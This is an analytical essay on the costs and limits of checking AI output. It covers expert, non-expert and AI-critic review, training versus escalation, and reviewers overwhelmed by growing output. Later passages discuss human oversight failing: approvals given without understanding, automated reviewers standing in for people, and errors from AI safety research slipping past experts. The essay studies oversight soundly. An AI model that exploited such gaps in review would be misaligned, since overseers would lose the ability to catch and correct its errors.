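The two rows that pair a critic with a person assume that the two miss errors independently. If they miss the same errors, the pair costs $16.60 per output when each missed error costs $200. Even if their misses are independent, adding the non-expert to the critic costs $6.70 per output and catches 16 more errors per 1,000 outputs, so it saves money only when a missed error costs more than about $420.

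A critic also makes training less valuable, because the reviewer's extra skill matters only for errors the critic missed. A reviewer whose catch rate rises from 40% to 55% catches 15 more errors per 1,000 outputs when working alone, but only 6 more when working after the critic. Training then saves $1.20 an output instead of $3, so the course pays for itself after 834 outputs.

The table is unfair to some options. It includes no cost for the lawyer's false alarms, although the experts in earlier experiments rejected plenty of correct AI advice. It assumes that someone properly fixes every error that a critic or non-expert flags, and that a lawyer working from scratch makes no mistakes. It also assumes that the office can always hire a lawyer for the $20, but a small office may not find one at short notice.

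### How the ranking moves

Every form of checking is harder to justify when fewer answers are flawed, because the office pays for the same number of reviews but catches fewer errors. If only 1% of answers were flawed and each error did $200 of harm, the office would lose $2 an output with no check and $2.79 with the critic, so it would do best to check nothing. The critic would be worth using only if each error did more than about $330 of harm, compared with about $32 when 10% of answers were flawed. Training would save 30 cents an output and take 3,334 outputs to recover its cost.

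An office that can estimate the chance of error for each answer doesn't need to choose one option for everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads figures from financial documents, derives a rule for each item. In the notation used here, a review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − R/H

where q is the chance that the item is right and r is the chance that it is still wrong after the review. An average answer in the office has q = 0.90. The lawyer would leave r = 0.02, so at $200 an error the right-hand side is 0.88 and the lawyer shouldn't read it. Among the 200 routed answers, q is 0.70 and the right-hand side is 0.84, so the lawyer should read those. Put another way, with these prices a lawyer's review is worth buying for any answer with more than a 12.5% chance of being flawed. At $1,000 an error, that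 threshold drops to 2.5%.

False alarms affect some options more than others. In the tests by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, o3-mini flagged 96% of the flawed science solutions and 44.5% of the sound ones. At $200 an error, a critic with those rates would cost the office $9.81 an output, almost the same as the critic in the table, though it would send the lawyer about 400 false alarms instead of 45. At $50 an error, it would cost more than twice as much as the table's critic, and at $1,000, less than a third as much.

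The savings from AI flags also depend on how long staff take to check each one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of checking payments under SNAP, the US food assistance program. In one, staff reviewed the categories of a case most likely to contain errors. The other combined such reviews with AI flags. Among the jurisdictions where both methods brought errors below the target, the ordinary reviews cost a median of 8 times as much as the combination when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when it took 10. When the simulation made staff better at ordinary reviews, so that they succeeded 80% of the time, the ratio was 2.8. Adding AI flags saved money in every version, but much of the saving depended on assuming that staff were poor at ordinary reviews and quick at checking flags.

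### Measured prices

The best published figures on the cost of expert review come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on work tasks supplied by experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, which cost $361. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

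The invented figure of $20 a review is much too low for work that fills most of a day. If one output in ten is flawed and an expert catches 80% of errors, an $86 review is better than no check only when an error does more than $1,075 of harm.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated whether using AI saves money if an expert reviews the result and redoes it when it isn't good enough. Leaving out the model's own small cost, that comes to

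$86 + (1 − w) × $361

where w is the share of tasks on which the model's work was good enough. The method saves money only when w exceeds 86/361, or about 24%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work more expensive. GPT-5, at 39%, cut the cost by about 15%. With a model that succeeded 90% of the time, the total would fall to about $122, and the review would account for 70% of it. Better models therefore make the price of checking more important, at least for as long as somebody insists on checking everything.

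This calculation assumes that the expert recognizes every bad result, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They asked other experts to rate the cases in which GPT-5's work had been judged worse than a person's, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Even a few such errors can cause most of the harm. If 97 of the office's 100 flawed answers did $100 of harm each and the other 3 did $10,000 each, the average would be $397, and those 3 answers would account for about three-quarters of the total. An office that based H on a typical mistake would spend too little on checking. It would save the most by finding out which answers could do $10,000 of harm.

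In 23% of the same ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first one and preferred GPT-5's work to the person's. Choosing between two documents depends on taste more often than spotting an error in a contract does, but this disagreement is still a reason to doubt the table's assumption that the lawyer raises no false alarms.

Expert pay is harder to estimate. The $86 is based on median wages of about $47 an hour, which Patwardhan and colleagues say probably underestimates what such experienced people cost. At that rate, a ten-minute review would cost about $8. If a non-expert review costs $5, the expert would be the better choice when an error costs more than about $75, compared with $375 in the example. An office that already employs a lawyer with spare time may therefore have little reason to train anyone else, while one that pays an outside firm by the hour may have good reason to.

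The price of automated critics is the best documented. Cloudflare reports that its AI reviews of code changes cost $1.19 on average, with the simplest changes costing 20 cents and those that needed the full set of AI reviewers costing $1.68. Engineers kept revising their code, so the system reviewed each proposed change 2.7 times on average, for a total of about $3.25. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes an automated system that verifies several attempts at a long task and selects one. Selection cost $1.44 a task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8, and some errors that appeared in every attempt still got through. These prices are so far below any expert's that the errors a critic misses and the time people spend on its false alarms matter much more than its fee.

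*The Checking Problem* (2026), which studies AI tools for regulated firms, estimated the share of output that people must review to keep errors within a set tolerance. With a plain tool it was 100%, because reviewers could not tell which outputs were safe to skip. With a tool that cited its sources and stated its confidence, it was 49%. Having the tool verify its own work as well reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and was the only setup that exceeded the tolerance. Reading 49% of the answers would lower the lawyer's cost in the example from $20 to $9.80 an output. An office that estimates its own share from past cases with known outcomes may set it too low, since hindsight understated the amount of review by a factor of about 2.7.

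### Training or escalation: Garicano's model

Long before AI, economists studied the choice between teaching workers more and sending problems to specialists. In Garicano's model (*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, 2000), teaching everyone everything is expensive, and so is matching each problem with somebody who can solve it. The best arrangement in the model is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists.

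Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version with one kind of worker and one kind of expert. A worker with knowledge x can solve the easiest share x of all problems and escalates the rest. Each escalation takes up t units of an expert's time. The worker's pay is w + kx²/2, so each extra bit of knowledge costs more than the last. The firm does best by adding knowledge until the next bit costs as much as the expert time it saves, which happens at

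x = (k + 2w) × t / (2k)

With values that Xu, Hou and colleagues use in their figures (w = 0.25, k = 0.8, t = 0.5), workers should be able to solve 41% of problems. If each escalation takes more expert time (t = 0.8), that share rises to 65%.

For the contract office, this suggests training staff on the questions that come up every week and escalating the unusual ones. It should train them further if the lawyer is slow or expensive to consult, and less if the lawyer is easy to reach. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated from data on US lawyers that organizing work in this kind of hierarchy raised output by at least 30%, although the estimate relies on the theory being roughly right. However, in a related model from Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006), less skilled workers in a hierarchy learn and earn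 relatively less than they would working alone.

In Garicano's model, workers know when a problem is beyond them, but reviewers of AI output often don't, so his model overstates how reliable escalation would be in practice.

The model also ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything a worker can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption, because people and AI systems each solve some problems that the other can't. An office then can't assume that the assistant will make its errors mostly on hard questions. The assistant might summarize the case law well but misread a date that any employee would have got right, which makes a non-expert's check worth more than the model implies.

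Xu, Hou and colleagues extended the model to AI that makes mistakes. When AI does the easier tasks and workers must check all of them, the firm should employ fewer, more knowledgeable workers. In an example where the AI handles 40% of problems and gets 10% of those wrong, checking takes 40% as long as doing the task, and redoing a wrong one takes 80% as long. The firm then needs 21% less worker time, and the best level of worker knowledge rises from 41% to 51%, because the firm pays for knowledge in fewer people while each escalation costs the same as before. If the firm instead uses AI to help its experts answer questions faster, the best level of worker knowledge falls, and the firm should rely more on escalation.

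The extended model and the cost formula disagree about what happens when AI makes fewer mistakes. Under the cost formula, training becomes less valuable because there are fewer errors to catch. Under the extended model, workers should know more, because less rework means even fewer workers to pay for. The two differ because Xu, Hou and colleagues assume that workers catch every AI error, and knowledge helps only by reducing the experts' work. The cost formula is a closer fit for an office whose reviewers miss 45% to 60% of errors. Knowledge in the extended model means knowledge of the work itself, which in the office is contract law.

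### When a small difference in checking ability matters a lot

The table treats a reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but reviewers decide how much effort to put into checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that decision. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2026, according to *The verification divide*, an online training page.

A worker in the model can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check. The worker gains something when the result is right, loses something when it is wrong, and dislikes effort. If the worker is right a share a of the time and the AI a share m, a delegated task comes out right with probability

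m + (1 − m) × φ × a

where φ is the chance that the worker catches an AI error, and then redoes the task. It rises with the effort spent on checking and with the worker's checking ability, and each extra minute helps less than the last, much as in Lijo's formula.

Both the benefit and the effort are proportional to the share of tasks the worker delegates, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. As a result, the worker's behavior changes abruptly at certain levels of ability.

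In the paper's example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A fast worker, who takes 1 unit of effort to do a task, does everything by hand at a checking ability of 0.35. At 0.36, this worker gives every task to the AI and checks the results fairly carefully, and the share of right results falls from 75% to about 74%. The worker is better off because delegating takes less effort, but the employer, who cares more about errors, is slightly worse off. A slower worker, who takes 2 units of effort to do a task, delegates everything at any checking ability. Below an ability of about 0.17, this worker doesn't check at all and gets 65% right. At 0.5, the worker checks enough to get 76% right, which is better than doing the work by hand.

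A training course that raises the slower worker's ability from 0.10 to 0.16 therefore changes nothing, because checking still isn't worth the effort to them. One that raises the fast worker's ability from 0.35 to 0.36 makes the results slightly worse. Once a weak checker is past the threshold, though, further gains in ability quickly improve the results. A better AI can also do harm, because it leads more weak checkers to stop working by hand. The workers in the model aren't lazy or gullible, and they know exactly how good the AI is. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI, the harm spread to more of them.

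The jumps occur because reviewers choose whether to check, but a missed error may cost the office $200 and the reviewer nothing. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checking makes more workers check if the employer can observe it. Such rewards might raise the catch rate more than a training course would, but workers paid to tick boxes may tick them without checking.

This is a theory, and its sharp thresholds depend partly on its assumptions. When Huang and colleagues made heavy delegation increasingly unattractive, workers in the model delegated some of their tasks and the change became smoother. They also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the clinician with AI in 39.5%, and the AI alone in 36.8%. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 36.8%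 and 39.5% is a single X-ray, so the estimate illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the clinician.

Field evidence is mixed. *The verification divide* describes a trial in which Kenyan small-business owners got advice from GPT-4. Owners who were already doing well increased revenue and profit by about 15%, while struggling owners lost nearly 10%, apparently because they followed poor advice. However, the weakest customer service staff at Alibaba gained most from AI, as did less experienced programmers in three company trials. Workers in those jobs tend to find out quickly whether an answer worked, unlike someone reviewing a contract clause. None of these studies grouped people by how well they could check AI output, so they don't test the model directly.

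Lijo found something close to the predicted jump, but in an AI reviewer. The reviewer was told that looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and that a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. As the stated error rate rose, the average amount of checking increased smoothly, but almost every individual review checked either everything or nothing. At a 5% error rate, where the expected time lost was nearly the same either way, 54% of reviews checked everything. An office that looked only at the average would have thought the reviewer moderately careful, although about half of its briefs were going out almost unchecked.

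## How much checking capacity training can buy

The cost comparison assumed that the office always has the same 1,000 answers to check, but if staff find their AI assistant useful, they will produce more next year. The main argument against relying on training is that AI output can grow much faster than the number of reviewers or the speed at which they work. A proper review takes some minimum amount of time, so if output does grow that fast and a person has to review all of it, the share that gets a proper review must fall, however good the reviewers' training is.

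Suppose the office's staff produce 1,000 answers a month, and reviewing them at ten minutes each keeps one reviewer busy full time. Output doubles every year, and a course teaches the reviewer to review each answer just as well in five minutes.

| | Answers per month | Share an untrained reviewer can check | Share a trained reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| After 1 year | 2,000 | 50% | 100% |
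| After 2 years | 4,000 | 25% | 50% |
| After 3 years | 8,000 | 12.5% | 25% |

The course doubles capacity once, and a year of growth uses that up. After that, the trained reviewer falls short just as the untrained one did a year earlier. Assuming that the course halves review time is also generous. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the consultants who got training materials finished about a sixth faster than those with GPT-4 alone, and fewer of them got the right answer.

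A course that raises the catch rate holds its value better than one that raises speed. If a reviewer still checks 1,000 answers a month but catches 55% of the flawed ones instead of 40%, they catch 15 more errors a month, whether staff produce 1,000 answers or 8,000. At $200 an error, that is worth $3,000 a month, three times the one-off price of the course. But 8,000 answers would include 800 flawed ones, and the course would only cut the number missed from 760 to 745, so training can be worth its price and still do little about the growth in errors.

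### Three versions of the argument

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the argument mathematically. The work of reviewing is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes, and it has to fit within the reviewers' available time. Suppose this work grows by a share g each year, and training multiplies capacity by b once. If capacity stays the same otherwise, the training postpones overload by

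ln b / ln(1 + g)

years. The growth rate matters far more than the quality of the course:

| Yearly growth in review work | Time bought by halving review time | Time bought by cutting it by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 100% | 1 year | 4 months |

At 5% growth, nobody would complain about a course that kept the office out of trouble for 14 years.

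Hiring only delays the same problem. If the office added half a trained reviewer every year, overload would come after two years instead of one, and a year later the office could review only 5,000 of 8,000 answers. To keep up permanently, it would have to double its reviewers every year, as the number of answers does. Slowing the growth in answers works better. If that growth fell from 100% to 30% a year, the office's spare capacity would last 2.6 times as long.

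Naito applies the argument only where errors do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, a person or organization answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit material. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. Naito exempts a fixed medical staff using AI for diagnosis, because the number of patients determines the workload and the institution controls that number.

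In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare how fast AI agents generate decisions that need approval with how fast a person can understand them. Once the first rate is far enough above the second, they argue, reviewers keep approving decisions but rely on signs such as a passed automated test. Nobody then both understands a change and has the authority to approve it. Better training can move the point at which this happens but can't remove it. Their argument assumes, among other things, that every decision is approved individually, that reviewers are under pressure to work fast, and that no one answers for whole batches of decisions. It doesn't cover decisions that are easy to reverse.

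Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate the threshold, and say their argument doesn't need an estimate. That makes the argument hard to dispute but not very informative. For any reviewer, some volume of output is too much to check, and an office needs to know whether it is near that volume.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the argument to the whole economy. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. Firms will then find it profitable to use output that nobody has verified. In their model, reviewing capacity may also shrink as AI takes over the routine work of junior staff, which is Olga Pirog's worry about future experts. Catalini and colleagues still want firms and governments to invest in training, including practice on tasks simulated by AI, which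 they expect to shorten the time needed to master a field.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the main estimates are based on the 564 developers active for at least three months.

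By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. Because other things also changed at the company, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.5 times on their more cautious estimate. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase whatever its cause. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

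The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
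| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

These counts are approximate, since the shares and the growth in volume may start from slightly different months. Pull requests with human comments rose by about two-thirds, only a little more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept commenting on about the same number of pull requests and let the rest through, with or without an approval. The middle row isn't a count of careless reviews, since someone may read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

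This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's account of approvals without understanding, but it doesn't show a threshold at which careful review stops. The reviewers were professional developers, so lack of training in the subject is an unlikely explanation.

The company's merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. One could read this as proof that the missing reviews weren't needed.

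The merge rate counts what reviewers let through, so it can't support that reading. If reviewers become more lenient, or an AI system approves code in their place, the rate stays high whether or not the code is good. The revert rate is better evidence because reverts happen after the code is in use, but it only captures faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo rather than patch. A security hole that nobody has found doesn't change either rate.

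He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after adjusting for how busy the developers were. That test counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks, so it would miss a colleague's repair or a fault that surfaced a month later. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

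The company's figures are decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. They don't show whether the AI reviewers catch what human comments used to catch, whether those comments had caught little, or whether undetected faults are accumulating. Planting known errors in changes with and without human review would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

### How well the premises hold

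Some evidence directly supports the first premise, that proper review takes a minimum amount of time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who got fewer hours per application when they were promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. At the software company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each review probably required more time while reviewers had less time available.

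But the minimum review time depends on the task. Confirming a quotation with a page number takes a minute, and a program that looks up every citation takes no reviewer time. Narrowing a task so that its review takes a fifth as long would let the office keep up for another 2.3 years if output doubled annually, longer than any course is likely to. Reid and colleagues point out that software is also an exception among the jobs AI agents do, because many errors in code show up quickly. Errors in a law office's work can take much longer to appear.

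The evidence that output is growing faster than reviewers can check it is strongest for code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source projects from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. The median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, or nearly 60% a year.

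People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests in these projects that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents became common. The share for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap vanished when every contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. It fell less, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout.

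Review comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on others. Part of that drop may come from longer code, since a reviewer who makes the same number of comments on every change will make fewer per line as the changes grow. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a worse situation in open-source projects, where most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. The two studies may have looked at quite different projects, so the level of review in open source is uncertain.

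Evidence from outside software mostly shows jumps in output. Naito reports that researchers who took up language models increased their output of preprints by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. A jump can overwhelm an institution, but the argument that training can never catch up holds only if output keeps growing year after year. If adopting AI made everyone write 50% more and growth then stopped, a single round of hiring and training could absorb the increase. The software company's gains were still rising with use when the data ended, and nobody knows where they will level off.

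Whether the institution controls the volume of work to be checked may matter most. A patent office can't tell inventors to stop applying. The software company overloaded its reviewers by setting an output target that it could have changed. An office whose own employees write the AI-assisted emails is like the software company, but it becomes more like the patent office if it has to keep up with a competitor or a flood of AI-written letters from outside.

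The argument is also based on the number of outputs, but the office cares about the number of errors. If output grew eightfold and the flaw rate fell from 10% to 1.25%, the office would still have 100 flawed answers to find, but they would be much harder to spot among 8,000 answers instead of 1,000. Naito replies that errors still rise whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls, and that better AI encourages people to submit more. The number of errors could hold steady or rise, and the office can measure which is happening in its own work.

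### Limits, samples and faster tools

Because the growth rate matters so much, Naito proposes controlling it. An institution would estimate the work each submission causes from features that anyone can count, such as pages and patent claims, and cap the hours reviewers spend each week. People who send unusually long or numerous submissions would wait longer for the excess to be reviewed. In a simulation with assumed values, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect on the workload faded within about six years.

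A cap protects reviewers' hours, but people in the queue wait longer if demand keeps growing. A cap can also be challenged in court. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

An employer can set limits much more easily. It might allow staff to send only as many AI-assisted legal answers as the lawyer can review. The office gives up less than it seems to, because at $200 an error, each unreviewed answer has an expected loss of $20 and is worth producing only if its value to the office is higher.

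Sampling gets around the volume problem in a different way, because the number of checks needed to detect a high error rate hardly depends on how many outputs there are. If a share f of outputs is flawed, the chance that n random checks include none of them is

(1 − f)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this arithmetic for audits of AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research that AI had helped to produce and ask the people responsible to explain it, without AI help and at short notice. A failed audit would pause any release that relied on the work. If people didn't understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they didn't understand 5%, the same chance would take 90 audits. No company has tried these audits yet, and the hope that they would make people review more carefully is based on earlier research about accountability.

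When the office checks only a sample of answers, training still saves time as the number of answers grows. The figure of 90 applies only if the checker recognizes every flaw. If 5% of answers are flawed, an untrained reviewer who catches 40% of them would need 228 checks to have the same 99% chance of catching one. A trained reviewer who catches 55% would need 166, and a lawyer who catches 80% would need 113. At ten minutes a check, the course would save about ten hours each time the office ran the test, whether staff had produced 1,000 answers or 100,000. False alarms would reduce that saving.

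However, sampling leaves most of the flawed answers in use. If 400 of 8,000 answers were flawed, 90 perfect checks would find four or five. The office would learn that the assistant is unreliable on some kind of question and could stop using it for that. Sampling suits work where someone is responsible for the assistant's overall record, an arrangement Romanchuk and Bondar also suggest as a solution. It works poorly when a single contract is worth more than all the others.

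Faster tools are the remaining possible way to increase checking capacity. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's automated code reviewer could find a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. If an AI system does the checking, capacity can grow as fast as output. But when given little computation, the reviewer did worse on AI-written code than on human-written code.

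Romanchuk and Bondar think that more automated checks would make human review worse, because each one gives a hurried reviewer another green mark to rely on instead of reading the work. They offer reasoning but no measurements. At the software company, human comments became rarer as AI reviews spread, but the volume of work rose at the same time, so the timing isn't enough to tell which caused the decline. Naito thinks that a tool raises capacity only once, as a training course does, if a person still has to confirm its findings. It changes the growth problem only if people accept its verdict without checking, and the reliability of the review then depends on the errors the tool shares with the system it reviews.

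### What EU law expects of trained people

The European Union's AI Act gives trained people a larger role than the volume argument would. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required companies that develop AI systems and organizations that use them at work to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its risks.

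The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, weakened that duty from July 27, 2026. Under the new wording, quoted by 9am.works (2026), organizations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so an organization has to make an effort but doesn't have to show that its staff learned to catch errors.

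Articles 14 and 26 set stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding what the system can and can't do, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding the output. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. An assistant that explains contract clauses to an office worker probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply to the office.

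The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, they are delayed by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The human oversight duties will therefore apply from December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, and there is no record yet of how regulators enforce them.

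Naito objects that such rules set out what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep up with the volume. Article 26 sets no number of outputs per person. A regulator could read the duty to support overseers as including enough time, but an employer could also meet the wording with a course and a job title. The disagreement is over whether a competent overseer will have time to do the job. Deployers could settle that for their own systems by recording how long overseers spend on each output and how many planted errors they catch in busy and quiet weeks. Without such records, an inspector would see only who took the course.

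### Where the disagreements lie

Some of the people who worry most about volume still want human reviewers but would give them more time. For example, He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, set targets for how much people review and how deeply, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Naito doesn't object to any of this but expects it only to delay the overload. Naito and He's group differ on how long output will keep growing and whether the organization can restrain that growth. An employer could work out which view fits its own case from a few quarters of records on outputs and minutes per review. If growth levels off after staff have adopted AI, time and budget may be enough. If it keeps compounding, the employer will have to limit volume or give up reviewing every output.

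Bodkin and colleagues insist more strictly on human understanding. They think AI companies will lose track of their own research because of its volume, long before it becomes too difficult for people to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They argue that AI review is no substitute for people who can explain what they have built until someone can show that it is adequate.

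Trębacz and colleagues also say that the volume of code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly, but they respond by putting an automated reviewer on every change. They describe it as a support for human judgment, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much safety the automated layer adds when people read less. A company could measure this by randomly choosing some AI-approved changes for full human review, then comparing the serious faults that surface later in those changes and in the rest. The software company studied by He and colleagues had both kinds of change but did not assign them at random.

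Other researchers doubt that more time would help. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI agents to research whether future AI systems will be safe. They argue that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how far a test of one system's honesty predicts the behavior of a more capable one.

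The number of documents is only one of their reasons for expecting errors to get past experts. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems make mistakes unlike those of human colleagues, so experienced reviewers may look in the wrong places. Later research may use arguments that no person can follow. Because the agents share training data and methods, many studies that seem to support each other may all contain the same error.

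Bowkis and colleagues therefore look for better ways to train the AI agents, including scalable oversight, rather than better ways to train reviewers. Their paper is mainly an argument about an unusually hard case. They note that in most fields later experience exposes mistakes, but a wrong verdict on a dangerous AI system might come to light only after the system had done the damage. A contract clause falls in between, because a court may eventually rule on it, but often only after the office has relied on it for years.

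An experiment could test whether reviewers need more time or lack the judgment to catch errors. Researchers would plant errors in AI output, give trained non-experts and domain experts ten minutes, an hour or a day with each one, and record both catches and false alarms. If the catch rate kept rising with time, there would be a good case for giving reviewers more of it. If the rate leveled off early, extra hours would help little. Freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each GPT-4 answer did no better than if they had accepted it, which suggests an early limit for laypeople, at least with that kind of help. The question is open for experts. The planted errors would also have to include mistakes that AI systems make on their own, since Bowkis and colleagues expect those to be the hardest to see.
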